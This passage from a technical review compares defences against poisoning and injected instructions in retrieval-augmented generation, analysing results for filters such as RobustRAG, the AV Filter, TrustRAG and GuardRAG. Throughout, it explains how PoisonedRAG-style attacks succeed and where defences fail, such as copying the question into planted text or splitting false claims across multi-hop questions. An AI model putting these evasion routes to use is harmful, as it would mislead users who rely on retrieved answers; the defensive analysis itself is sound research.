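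s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α · trust + β · r,

where n(c) is the number of claims that support it, trust is a rough rating of its website, and r is its retrieval score. MIRAGE then removes claims one at a time as long as this raises the sum of the remaining scores, plus the support and minus the contradiction between the remaining claims.

MIRAGE gives the generator the claims only if contradictions make up no more than a set share of the remaining links and the claims come from a minimum number of websites. Otherwise, the generator answers from closed-book knowledge. Eletter and colleagues set the thresholds using a fifth of each dataset, so MIRAGE needs calibration but no training.

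They tested it on four datasets of long answers, after GPT-4o-mini had introduced subtle errors into the documents. With GPT-4o-mini also as the generator, the average factuality score was as follows:

| Documents | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

When half of the documents were altered, MIRAGE scored higher than the model did from memory alone, so it must have found useful claims in the unaltered half. When all were altered, it blocked the documents for nearly every question and scored only two points higher than the model did from memory alone.

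The errors in this test were also easier to detect than a coordinated attack. GPT-4o-mini altered the documents without a common false answer, so the errors often conflicted. A *PoisonedRAG* attacker makes every planted text name Tim Cook, so the claims support one another and may pass both conditions if they are spread over enough websites. A lone false claim can also pass if no other document covers its subject and the search for counter-evidence finds nothing against it. With no contradictions, removing the claim would lower the total.

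### When planted documents are in the majority

Suppose three documents name Tim Cook as a company's CEO and two name Sam Altman. The three may be planted and Altman the real CEO, or the two may be planted and Cook the real CEO. The text of all five documents could be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only their text must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. More computing or a better NLI model can't change this. The system needs other information, such as the generator's memory or a reason to trust some sources more than others.

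Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, saying that useful genuine documents must outnumber planted ones. The original *PoisonedRAG* attack far exceeded it, filling nearly all of the top five places on NQ. Retrieving ten documents instead of five brings in more genuine ones, but those without the answer aren't counted in the vote. Since Zhang and colleagues usually found fewer than three supporting texts in the top five, three planted texts may be enough for a majority.

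Even a clear majority of genuine documents doesn't ensure a correct answer. Shen and colleagues made a test favourable to the defences by replacing every irrelevant document with a reworded version of a relevant one. They injected instructions into the last four of ten documents. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, accuracy was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG, even though the six genuine documents contained the answer.

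### Can search rank make up for numbers?

Shen and colleagues argue that rank is worth using because engineers have spent more than two decades making search engines resistant to manipulation, so the top places are hard for attackers to reach. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because they think attackers can manipulate it.

Relying on document rank helps a defence when the poisoned document is low in the list and can hurt when it is at the top. In tests with one poisoned document among ten, GPT-4o-mini with ReliabilityRAG answered 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly when that document was last and 60% when it was first.

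The version of ReliabilityRAG for larger document sets depends on rank even more. It draws 20 random pairs of documents, has the generator answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. Each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. With Mistral on RealtimeQA and 50 documents, an injected instruction succeeded about 1% of the time when it was in the last-ranked document and 22% when it was in the first.

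That 22% is well above what the paper's worked example might suggest. In the example, planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, so the chance that a pair is clean is 0.9², or 81%. The chance that at least half of the 20 pairs are clean is then at least 97.9%. One document at the top of a list of 50 also holds about 10% of the weight, but Shen and colleagues point out that its share rises when the system drops irrelevant documents. If useful documents hold only 26% of the other documents' weight, the planted one's share becomes about 30%, and the chance of a clean pair falls to 49%. The theorem then no longer applies, because it requires more than half of the pairs to be clean on average.

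The experiments also don't test whether it is hard for an attacker to reach the top ranks. Shen and colleagues re-ordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, then placed the planted document at a rank they chose. In a company's own database, rank usually depends on similarity to the question, and an attacker can raise that similarity by copying the question into the document. Rank may be useful evidence in web search, but there is much less reason to trust it in such a database.

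### Questions that need two documents

A defence that answers from each document separately can fail even when only one document is planted. Suppose the question is "In which city was the CEO of OpenAI born?" One genuine document says that Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and another says that he was born in Chicago. Neither answers the question alone, so the generator should write "I don't know" for both, unless it supplies the missing fact from its training. The attacker can put both steps of the answer in a single text, which says that Tim Cook, the CEO of OpenAI, was born in Mobile, Alabama, so the planted text may be the only one that produces an answer.

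The planted document is then the only one that yields an answer. In RobustRAG, n is 1 and the threshold is 0.3, so the method keeps "Mobile". ReliabilityRAG and RADAR discard documents without an informative answer, which leaves only the planted one. The result would be the same with ten genuine documents if none contained both facts.

RobustRAG can also put neighbouring documents into groups and take one answer per group. This helps when an answer depends on two facts and both happen to fall into the same group, but it reduces the number of votes. Ten documents in groups of three give only four votes, and one planted document can corrupt the answer of its whole group.

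Xiang and colleagues limited their experiments to questions that one document can answer. For other questions, they suggest voting separately on parts that one document can answer. To find where the head of OpenAI was born, the system would first ask who runs OpenAI and then where that person was born. However, a mistake in the first answer carries over to the second question. If planted documents make "Tim Cook" win the first vote, the system will ask where Tim Cook was born, and genuine documents will correctly answer "Mobile", which is the wrong answer to the original question.

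## Which training-free defences need to see inside a model?

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG take an answer from each document separately, so they struggle with questions that need information from two documents. An operator who can see inside the generator can instead give it all the documents together and measure how strongly each one affects the answer. These defences don't change the model's weights, but they can't directly protect a model that returns only text.

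### Measuring attention passage by passage

When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much that token contributes. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if one planted passage among ten determines the answer, it should receive an unusual amount of attention. Their Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) removes passages on this basis.

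A model calculates attention many times over, in several layers and in parallel units called heads. The filter averages all of these into one weight A_ij from input token j to answer token i. The score of a passage is

Σ A_ij,

where i runs over all the tokens of the answer and j over the α tokens of the passage that receive the most attention. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and all tokens. With a small α, a passage gains little from being long. The filter then divides each score by the total for all passages, which gives every passage a percentage share.

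Models tend to attend more to text near the end of the prompt, so the filter first sorts the passages by attention to reduce the effect of position. It then calculates the variance of the passages' shares, which average 10% when there are ten passages. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation on the rest. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator believes an attacker could have planted. In the main tests, this limit was one passage in ten, which was also the number actually planted.

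Suppose a passage naming Tim Cook as CEO of OpenAI receives 40% of the attention, and nine other passages share the rest equally. The variance is 100, so the filter removes the passage. At 25%, the variance would be 25 and the passage would stay. The filter therefore removes a single planted passage only if it receives more than about a quarter of the attention.

The threshold is the average variance plus one standard deviation, calculated from clean documents for RealtimeQA questions with Llama 2 as the generator. Choudhary and colleagues used it unchanged for every model, but it depends on the number of passages. With five passages, the average share is 20%, and a passage with just over 30% would exceed the threshold. An operator who retrieves five passages should recalibrate it.

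The table gives results for short RealtimeQA questions, with all tokens counted and one planted passage among ten. For GPT-4o, the attention came from a different model, Mistral 7B.

| Generator | ACC on clean documents, without → with filter | ASR, injected instruction | ASR, *PoisonedRAG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72% → 64% | 27% → 2% | 23% → 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% → 56% | 88% → 5% | 17% → 7% |
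| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% → 67% | 14% → 3% | 29% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 56% → 57% | 50% → 10% | 17% → 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 63% | 33% → 7% | 27% → 9% |

These are good results for a single planted text, which filters that look for groups tend to miss. But the best value of α changes with the model and the attack. With DeepSeek-R1 and α = 5, the ASR of *PoisonedRAG* rose from 17% to 20%. With Llama 2 and CorruptRAG, the filter lowered the ASR from 63% to 15% at α = 5, but only to 39% when it counted all tokens. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious way to choose α.

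Choudhary and colleagues report that their filter's accuracy is up to about 20 points higher than that of earlier defences. The largest gap is on multiple-choice questions with Mistral, where the filter reached 77% under injected instructions and RobustRAG's keyword version reached 57%. However, RobustRAG's certificate guarantees at least 71% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA with Mistral when one document in ten is planted. The comparison probably used RobustRAG's short-answer method instead of the majority vote designed for multiple-choice questions. On short answers, the filter led by less, with 65% to RobustRAG's 54%.

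The filter also relies on at least two genuine passages supporting the correct answer. If only one does, the generator may attend mostly to that passage, and the filter may remove it. This could be common on NQ, where supporting texts are often scarce. On clean NQ documents, the filter removed a passage for 36% of the questions with both Mistral and Llama 2, or about 3.6% of the harmless passages, since it could remove only one of the ten per question. The filter can also miss planted passages when there are several, because they share the attention and so keep its variance low. If five planted passages out of ten each receive 15% of the attention and the others 5%, the variance is only 25, although the planted passages receive three quarters of the attention.

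### Stopping documents from attending to one another

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) introduces SDAG, which changes the generator's attention instead of measuring it. Normally, each token can attend to everything before it, including other documents. SDAG changes the attention mask, which specifies the earlier tokens each token may use, so that a token in a document can attend only to the instructions and to earlier tokens in the same document. Tokens in the question and the answer can still attend to everything before them, so the generator can combine facts from different documents.

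SDAG removes no documents and needs no threshold. The table compares its ASR with that of RAGDefender, the clustering filter, using Llama 8B and five documents.

| Dataset | Planted | No defence | RAGDefender | SDAG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 68% | 70% | 41% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 47% | 43% | 20% | 25% |
| NQ | 1 | 41% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 77% | 32% | 63% | 28% |
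| TriviaQA | 2 | 62% | 25% | 46% | 23% |
| NQ | 2 | 52% | 19% | 39% | 16% |

SDAG did much better than RAGDefender against one planted document but much worse against two. RAGDefender's 70% ASR on HotpotQA is far above the 20% that its designers reported for a single planted passage. The number of retrieved documents seems to matter, because RAGDefender cut the ASR on HotpotQA from 66% to 25% when ten were retrieved.

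It isn't clear why SDAG works. Dekel and colleagues argue that planted documents can distort how the generator represents genuine ones, and they found that genuine documents were more likely to produce the correct answer under SDAG's mask. But in the main single-document tests, the planted document came last. Under the ordinary mask, tokens can't attend to later text, so the planted document could not have affected the genuine ones. The gain in those tests must have another cause, perhaps that a planted document is less persuasive when it can't attend to the documents before it.

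The new mask also differs from the one the model was trained with. When Dekel and colleagues gave the generators only the documents needed to answer HotpotQA questions, SDAG lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% with Llama, by three points with Qwen and by six with Mistral. Brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than recovered the loss, but the defence is then no longer training-free.

### Combining next-token probabilities

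RobustRAG's keyword version needs only the text the generator produces. A second version, decoding-based aggregation, needs the generator's next-token probabilities. The generator reads each passage separately and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The method combines these probabilities across passages, chooses a token, adds it to the shared answer, and repeats.

Suppose nine genuine passages each give "Sam" a probability of 0.8 as the next token and "Tim" a probability of 0, while one planted passage gives "Tim" a probability of 1. The plain average is then 0.72 for "Sam" and 0.1 for "Tim". The planted passage can't raise any token's average by more than 0.1, however persuasive it is.

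This version requires the probabilities of all the likely tokens at every step and control over which token comes next. A service that returns only finished text provides neither. Choudhary and colleagues ran it on their four open models but not on GPT-4o.

The decoding version's extra access didn't reliably improve protection. On short RealtimeQA questions with Llama 3.1, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 17% of the time against the decoding version and 6% against the keyword version. With Llama 2, it succeeded 5% of the time against both, but accuracy was 40% with decoding and 53% with keywords. Decoding did better only with DeepSeek-R1. Decoding also has the same weakness as other methods that read passages separately. On HotpotQA with Mistral, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 51% of the time against decoding, 25% against keywords and 14% against the AV Filter.

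### Finding suspicious words with gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, use the retriever's gradients to find the words that make a document rank highly. (They are not the team behind RAGDefender.) Their method works on each document separately:

1. For each token t, GMTP calculates g_t = ‖∇ Sim(q, d)‖, where Sim is the similarity of question q and document d, and the gradient is with respect to the token's embedding.
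2. It keeps up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, as long as these are above the document's average.
3. It masks these tokens and has BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, estimate the probability of each original token.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the result is below a threshold.

BERT can probably guess "CEO" if someone hides it in "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI", but it is much less likely to guess a token hidden in an optimised string of unrelated word pieces. With the DPR retriever on NQ, the average score was 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for those planted by *PoisonedRAG*. The threshold is a tenth of the average for relevant documents, so it would be about 3% here.

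Kim and colleagues set it using a sample of 1,000 training questions paired with documents known to be relevant. A company would need similar pairs for its own files, which is more work than collecting questions alone.

With DPR as the retriever, GMTP removed nearly every planted document in tests against three attacks on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. One of the attacks, AdvDecoding, optimises partly for fluency, and a perplexity filter caught only 21% to 62% of its documents. Against *PoisonedRAG* on NQ, GMTP lowered the ASR from 80% to 3.5%. Llama 2 7B was the only generator tested, but GMTP doesn't use the generator, so it can also run in front of a closed one.

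The main gap is that Kim and colleagues tested GMTP against the white-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, which optimises tokens for the retriever, and not the black-box version. They accept that GMTP may miss naturally written falsehoods, but say that without optimisation an attacker can't be sure of retrieval. However, the black-box version gets fluent passages retrieved by copying the question in front of them. BERT would probably find the words of an ordinary question easy to predict, so GMTP may miss these passages.

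TRACE, a newer method, needs an open generator because it uses the generator's gradients (*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It looks for the tokens in each document that most affect the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If a phrase such as "Tim Cook" is influential in several documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as the output, and raises an alarm if the documents again share influential tokens.

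In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacked document sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models and three datasets. It requires influential words to recur across documents, so it can't detect a lone planted text. Several genuine documents may also repeat a name such as "Sam Altman". On 17 clean sets with at least three passages supporting the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%.

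### When reading internals becomes training

Some detectors read the same kinds of signals but learn from examples how to interpret them. D-SCAN, by Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, is close to the AV Filter. It divides the attention each document receives by the document's length and calculates the entropy of the resulting shares:

H = −Σ w_k · log w_k,

where w_k is the share of document k. Five equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If one document has 60% and the other four have 10% each, it falls to 1.23. An operator could put a threshold on this number without training anything. D-SCAN instead trains a linear classifier on several such measures, for tokens as well as documents, so it isn't training-free.

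D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three datasets when two of the five documents were planted and Llama 3.1 8B generated ten answers per question. With one answer per question, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88. However, Kumar and Sahaym found that the planted documents had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones exactly 100. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Dividing by length should reduce this cue, but the test doesn't rule out that the classifier used it.

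Ren and colleagues found that Llama gave higher probabilities to its tokens when it answered from poisoned documents, and that its answers varied less over ten attempts. If a planted text makes the generator confident, it would add nothing to the part of RAGuard's leave-one-out score that depends on uncertainty.

*RevPRAG* more clearly requires training, because it fits a classifier to the generator's activations, the values that its layers calculate while it processes the text. In its own tests on HotpotQA, it had high detection rates and few false alarms for poison written in three different ways and for different numbers of planted texts. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. A classifier fitted to one model's activations also can't simply be reused on another model, because the layers may differ in number and size, and the same value can have a different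 meaning.

### Can an open model screen documents for a closed one?

A filter outputs a list of documents to keep, so an open model can do the filtering and a closed model can answer from the documents that remain. This could work for the AV Filter or TRACE, but it can't work for SDAG or decoding-based aggregation because they change how the generator writes the answer.

Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral's attention to filter documents for GPT-4o. This lowered the success rate of both attacks (first table), so another model's attention can help protect a closed model.

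RobustRAG's keyword version did slightly better on the same questions without access to the model's internals. Its ASR was 4% for both attacks, compared with 7% and 9% for the AV Filter, and its accuracy was one to two points higher. The open screener had a lower ASR on HotpotQA with α = 5, at 10% against 17% for injected instructions and 13% against 16% for *PoisonedRAG*, but its accuracy was no higher.

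This test covered one pair of models, with one planted passage among ten. The method works only if text that misleads GPT-4o also draws Mistral's attention. If Mistral ignores an instruction that GPT-4o follows, Mistral's attention may remain evenly spread, and the filter will then keep the planted passage. Choudhary and colleagues report overall success rates for the pair, which can't be used to work out how often this happened.

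An open screener can also judge the text directly. Ren and colleagues tested how well several open models could detect poisoned document sets without training. Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, higher than *RevPRAG*, but the larger Qwen2.5 14B had 0.63 to 0.73 and Llama 3.1 8B was close to chance. These differences suggest that an operator should test a screener before relying on it and shouldn't assume that a larger one is better. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether filtering on these judgements would protect a closed generator.

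## Do the gains hold from one generator to another?

TrustRAG, GuardRAG and RAGDefender each report tests of their defence with several generators. In the main tests, the ASR with the defence never exceeded 23% with any generator. On that measure, the claim that the defences work across models holds up well, but a low ASR shows a gain only if the ASR was high without the defence. The same papers also include other defences that protected one model and made another easier to mislead.

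### TrustRAG with three generators

Zhou and colleagues ran TrustRAG with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, an open model of 12 billion parameters. These are their results with one planted *PoisonedRAG* text per question:

| Dataset | Generator | ACC, no documents | ASR, no defence | ASR, TrustRAG | ACC, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mistral Nemo | 57% | 68% | 13% | 74% |
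| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 81% | 18% | 66% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 64% | 48% | 6% | 84% |
| NQ | Mistral Nemo | 70% | 51% | 11% | 67% |
| NQ | Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 73% | 9% | 82% |
| NQ | GPT-4o | 76% | 39% | 4% | 83% |
| MS MARCO | Mistral Nemo | 70% | 43% | 12% | 84% |
| MS MARCO | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 70% | 11% | 83% |
| MS MARCO | GPT-4o | 80% | 24% | 8% | 86% |

In all nine cases, TrustRAG cut the ASR by between two thirds and nine tenths. The drop in percentage points varied much more, from 16 for GPT-4o on MS MARCO to 64 for Llama on NQ, mostly because the models' ASRs differed so much without a defence. With TrustRAG, accuracy under attack was never more than five points below the same model's accuracy on clean documents with no defence, and in six cases it was higher.

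Part of Llama's gain may not come from the defence. On NQ, TrustRAG's clustering filter alone lowered Llama's ASR by 23 points, to 50%, but GPT-4o's by only four. The filter almost never finds a single planted text, and it should have passed the same documents to both models. It did remove some harmless documents, but it is hard to see why that would help Llama so much. A difference in the prompt between the two set-ups could explain the larger drop. Even if 50% is the fairer starting point, the complete defence lowered Llama's ASR to 9%.

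Without a defence, Llama also followed injected instructions far more often than the other models. The attacks succeeded against Llama at least 93% of the time on every dataset, compared with about 50% for Mistral and 28% to 41% for GPT-4o. But with TrustRAG, they succeeded slightly less often against Llama (2% to 7%) than against Mistral (8% to 9%).

TrustRAG prompts the generator for information from its training, so a model that scores higher without documents should also do better with TrustRAG. This held on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o had the highest score without documents, the highest accuracy with TrustRAG and the lowest ASR, and Llama did worst on all three. On NQ, however, Mistral and Llama both scored 70% without documents, but with TrustRAG Mistral scored 67% and Llama scored 82%.

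Across all nine cases, the correlation between closed-book score and accuracy with TrustRAG is 0.71, so closed-book score accounts for about 51% of the variation in accuracy. Much of this comes from Llama's low scores on HotpotQA. Without that case, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the share to 20%. Nine cases from three models are too few for a precise estimate, but closed-book knowledge evidently leaves much of the variation unexplained.

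Mistral trails Llama on NQ by nearly as much with clean documents, at 69% against 82%, as with poisoned ones, so the planted text doesn't explain the gap. TrustRAG raised Llama's accuracy on the clean documents by 11 points and Mistral's by none. Perhaps Mistral is worse at the second stage, which requires merging documents that agree, dropping those that conflict and judging the result. If so, an operator can't predict how well TrustRAG will work by testing only what a model knows.

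### What the filter removes and what the generator does with the rest

In TrustRAG, the generator takes part in the defence, so the generator's effect is hard to separate from the filter's. The two are easier to separate in GuardRAG, because its filter compares only documents. Jiao and colleagues tested it with six generators, which all received the same documents. Their nine tests combined three attacks with three datasets. For each question, they planted five texts and retrieved ten documents. The table gives the ASR in five of the tests and the average over all nine.

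| | HotpotQA, black-box | NQ, black-box | MS MARCO, black-box | MS MARCO, white-box | NQ, PoisonCraft | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned documents removed* | *100%* | *100%* | *95%* | *87%* | *98%* | *97%* |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 18% | 7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 2% | 13% | 0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 13% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 16% | 0% | 3.8% |
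| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 3% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 7% | 7.9% |

The ASR after a filter of this kind has two sources:

ASR = p · m + (1 − p) · b.

Here p is the share of questions for which at least one planted document gets past the filter, and m is the share of those questions on which the output contains the attacker's answer. On the remaining questions, the generator receives no planted text, and b is the share of these on which the output contains the attacker's answer anyway. Only p depends on the filter, while m and b depend largely on the generator.

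On HotpotQA with black-box *PoisonedRAG*, the filter removed 100% of the planted documents, so p was zero and the whole ASR was b. GPT-4o still had an ASR of 8%. Even if the 100% is rounded, at most two of up to 500 planted documents can have reached the generator, so at least six of GPT-4o's eight "successful attacks" happened without any planted text. GPT-4o may have made the mistake the attacker wanted on its own. If a question has only two plausible answers, such as yes and no, a wrong answer is usually the attacker's answer. To measure b, a researcher could ask the same questions with a clean corpus and count how often the attacker's phrase appears. Jiao and colleagues report accuracy on clean documents but not this number.

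On MS MARCO, the filter missed 5% of the planted documents, or about 25 of 500, so at most about 25 of the 100 questions still had a planted document. The number was probably at least ten, because in a separate analysis of this attack, the planted texts for 10% of the questions fell into more than one group, and GuardRAG removes only one group.

These limits show that two models can react very differently to the same surviving texts. GPT-4o's ASR was 2%, so the texts misled it on at most two of the ten or more questions that still had one. Llama 2 7B's ASR was 20%. If it gave the attacker's answer unprompted about as often as on NQ (3% of the time), the texts must have misled it on roughly 70% or more of those questions.

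An operator who replaces GPT-4o with a weaker model therefore keeps the filter's removal rate but may get a much higher attack success rate (ASR). Averaged over the nine tests, ASR varies less between the six models, from 3.4% to 7.9%, and by that standard GuardRAG worked with all of them.

GuardRAG's gain is known for only two generators, GPT-4o and Llama 2 13B, because Jiao and colleagues don't report undefended results for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 7B. With five planted texts on HotpotQA, GuardRAG lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 6% for Llama 2 13B and from 30% to 8% for GPT-4o. If GPT-5 resists planted texts even better than GPT-4o does, GuardRAG may add little protection.

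RAGDefender's filter doesn't use the generator either, and Kim and colleagues describe its protection as "generator-agnostic". They also used six generators. The first three columns of results below cover tests with equal numbers of planted and harmless passages. The last two cover tests with six planted passages to every harmless one, and compare the second of RAGDefender's two steps alone with the complete filter.

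| Generator | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | NQ, second step only | NQ, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 16% | 8% | 59% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 11% | 20% | 6% | 52% | 7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 9% | 20% | 10% | 59% | 7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 12% | 18% | 10% | 56% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9% | 9% | 3% | 51% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 2% | 36% | 3% |

"Generator-agnostic" is a fair description of the filter on NQ, where all six models ended up with an attack success rate between 8% and 12%, but not on HotpotQA, where the rate was 4% for GPT-4o and 20% for two of the open models.

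The generator matters most when the filter is weak. The gap between the best and worst models was 23 points with the second step alone and five with the complete filter. The same thing happened when Kim and colleagues changed the clustering method. The gap was 16 points with DBSCAN, nine with K-means and six with agglomerative clustering.

The three clustering methods also ranked in the same order with every generator. So if one version of a filter works better than another on one model, it will probably work better on other models too, although the ASR will change.

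The ASR with RAGDefender also varied with how the system feeds documents to the model. Kim and colleagues tested the filter in REPLUG and SELF-RAG, two RAG designs that differ from the usual one in how the model receives or requests documents. They kept Llama 2 7B as the generator and again planted six passages for each harmless one. On HotpotQA, the ASR with the filter was 24% in SELF-RAG and 32% in REPLUG, compared with 10% in the ordinary system. The range across the six generators in the ordinary system was narrower at the same ratio, from 6% to 17%.

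### Defences that help one model and harm another

Jiao and colleagues also ran three older defences on GPT-4o and Llama 2 13B. Each received the same ten retrieved documents as GuardRAG, with five planted texts per question. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Defence | GPT-4o, HotpotQA | GPT-4o, NQ | GPT-4o, MS MARCO | Llama 2 13B, HotpotQA | Llama 2 13B, NQ | Llama 2 13B, MS MARCO |
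|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 23% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| RobustRAG | 33% | 30% | 37% | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| InstructRAG | 87% | 78% | 87% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 46% | 37% | 40% | 48% | 30% | 42% |
| GuardRAG | 8% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 8% |

InstructRAG, which makes the generator reason about the documents before it answers, nearly tripled GPT-4o's ASR on HotpotQA and almost quadrupled it on MS MARCO, but changed Llama's ASR little. But with three planted texts, InstructRAG roughly halved Llama's ASR, for example from 68% to 34% on NQ, and changed GPT-4o's by at most five points.

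Zhou and colleagues found something similar with a different amount of poison, a single planted text, which makes a faulty implementation a less likely explanation. In their tests, InstructRAG lowered the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B by 36 to 40 points and that of Mistral Nemo by 7 to 11. It raised GPT-4o's by 15 points on HotpotQA and 11 on MS MARCO, and made no difference on NQ. Neither team explains why InstructRAG can help a weaker model and harm GPT-4o.

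With ReliabilityRAG, which looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another, the two models had nearly the same ASR, between 37% and 46% for GPT-4o and between 30% and 48% for Llama. This was a large improvement for Llama, but GPT-4o did worse than with no defence on two of the three datasets.

This makes sense, because ReliabilityRAG judges the documents by the answers that the model gives to each one alone, where a planted text has nothing to contradict it. When half of the documents carry the same false answer, and only some of the others carry the correct one, the false answers can easily form the largest set. GPT-4o resisted the attack more often when it read everything together, perhaps because it could compare the documents with one another and with what it remembered. Llama was so easily misled in that setting that it had little to lose. (Five planted texts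 in ten are also more than ReliabilityRAG's guarantees allow for. With three, it lowered the ASR of both models on every dataset, though only from 22% to 20% for GPT-4o on MS MARCO.)

In Zhou and colleagues' tests with one planted text, RobustRAG, which uses keyword voting, also protected some generators much more than others. Against injected instructions on NQ, it lowered the attack success rate from 93% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 50% to 4% for Mistral Nemo, but only from 41% to 38% for GPT-4o. On MS MARCO, GPT-4o's rate rose from 28% to 29%.

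Yet when Choudhary and colleagues tested RobustRAG with GPT-4o on news questions, injected instructions succeeded only 4% of the time. They retrieved ten documents, whereas Zhou and colleagues retrieved five, and a vote among five is easier to overturn. This can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral did well with five. Differences in the questions, the prompts or how each team extracted keywords from GPT-4o's answers may also have contributed.

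Defences that perform similarly with one model can also perform differently with another. Zhou and colleagues compared TrustRAG's accuracy with that of AstuteRAG and MADAM-RAG on RAMDocs, a dataset of conflicting documents published with MADAM-RAG.

| Defence | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AstuteRAG | 31.8% | 13.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| TrustRAG | 39.6% | 37.6% |

With Llama, AstuteRAG was less than three points behind MADAM-RAG. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored half as much. TrustRAG lost only two points, the paper's best evidence that it can carry over to a different model on questions that models can't answer from memory.

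AstuteRAG can work well with OpenAI's models. With GPT-4o and one planted text on NQ, its accuracy was 82% and its ASR was 6%, almost the same as TrustRAG's. It may need a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini to merge documents over several rounds without losing useful information, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. They also give no separate score for ordinary RAG with GPT-4o-mini, so it's unclear whether AstuteRAG was worse than no defence with that model.

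### Small samples

Most of these results rest on 100 questions per dataset. If 8 of 100 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 15%. If none succeed, it still reaches almost 4%. For two generators with rates of p₁ and p₂, each measured on n questions, the standard error of the difference is about

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

If two models both have rates near 10% on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is 4.2 points, so they have to differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions, a difference of under three points would be enough. Researchers usually give every generator the same questions, so they could detect somewhat smaller differences by comparing the models question by question.

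By this rough test, TrustRAG left Llama (18%) more exposed than GPT-4o (6%) on HotpotQA, but the difference between Llama and Mistral (13%) could be due to chance. With GuardRAG on MS MARCO under the black-box attack, Llama 2 7B's rate of 20% is distinguishable from those of the other five models, which range from 2% to 8% and are too close to rank. The jump from 30% to 87% with InstructRAG is far too large to be due to chance.

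Jiao and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of randomness in the models' output. But they used the same 100 questions each time, so averaging doesn't correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Kim and colleagues report two different ASRs for Gemini on NQ with six planted passages for each harmless one, 4% in one table and 2% in another. A small sample can produce a difference of this size by chance.

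### When one answer counts twice

Jiao et al. and Kim et al. measured accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) by phrase matching. An output that contains both the correct answer and the attacker's phrase therefore counts as correct and as a successful attack, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

The clearest case is GPT-5 with GuardRAG on NQ under the PoisonCraft attack, where the ASR was 13% and the accuracy was 99%. At least 12 of the 100 responses must have contained both the correct answer and the attacker's phrase, and at most one can have contained the attacker's phrase without the correct answer. GPT-5 had both the highest ASR and the highest accuracy of the six models in this test. It may have mentioned the false answer to reject it, or offered both answers, so the 13% is weak evidence that GPT-5 is easy to mislead.

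This overlap can distort comparisons between defences. When Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with the older defences and with no defence, the two rates added up to more than 100% in 18 of 60 results, none of which involved GuardRAG. The total reached 110% in the most extreme cases, such as undefended Llama 2 13B on MS MARCO, so at least a tenth of those answers contained both phrases. A filter that deletes a planted text also deletes the phrase in it, so the generator is less likely to mention that phrase. Phrase matching therefore favours such filters over defences that rely on the generator to reject the claim.

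However, phrase matching can't account for InstructRAG's result with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had discussed the planted claims and then rejected them, its accuracy would have stayed high, but on HotpotQA it fell from 73% to 14%.

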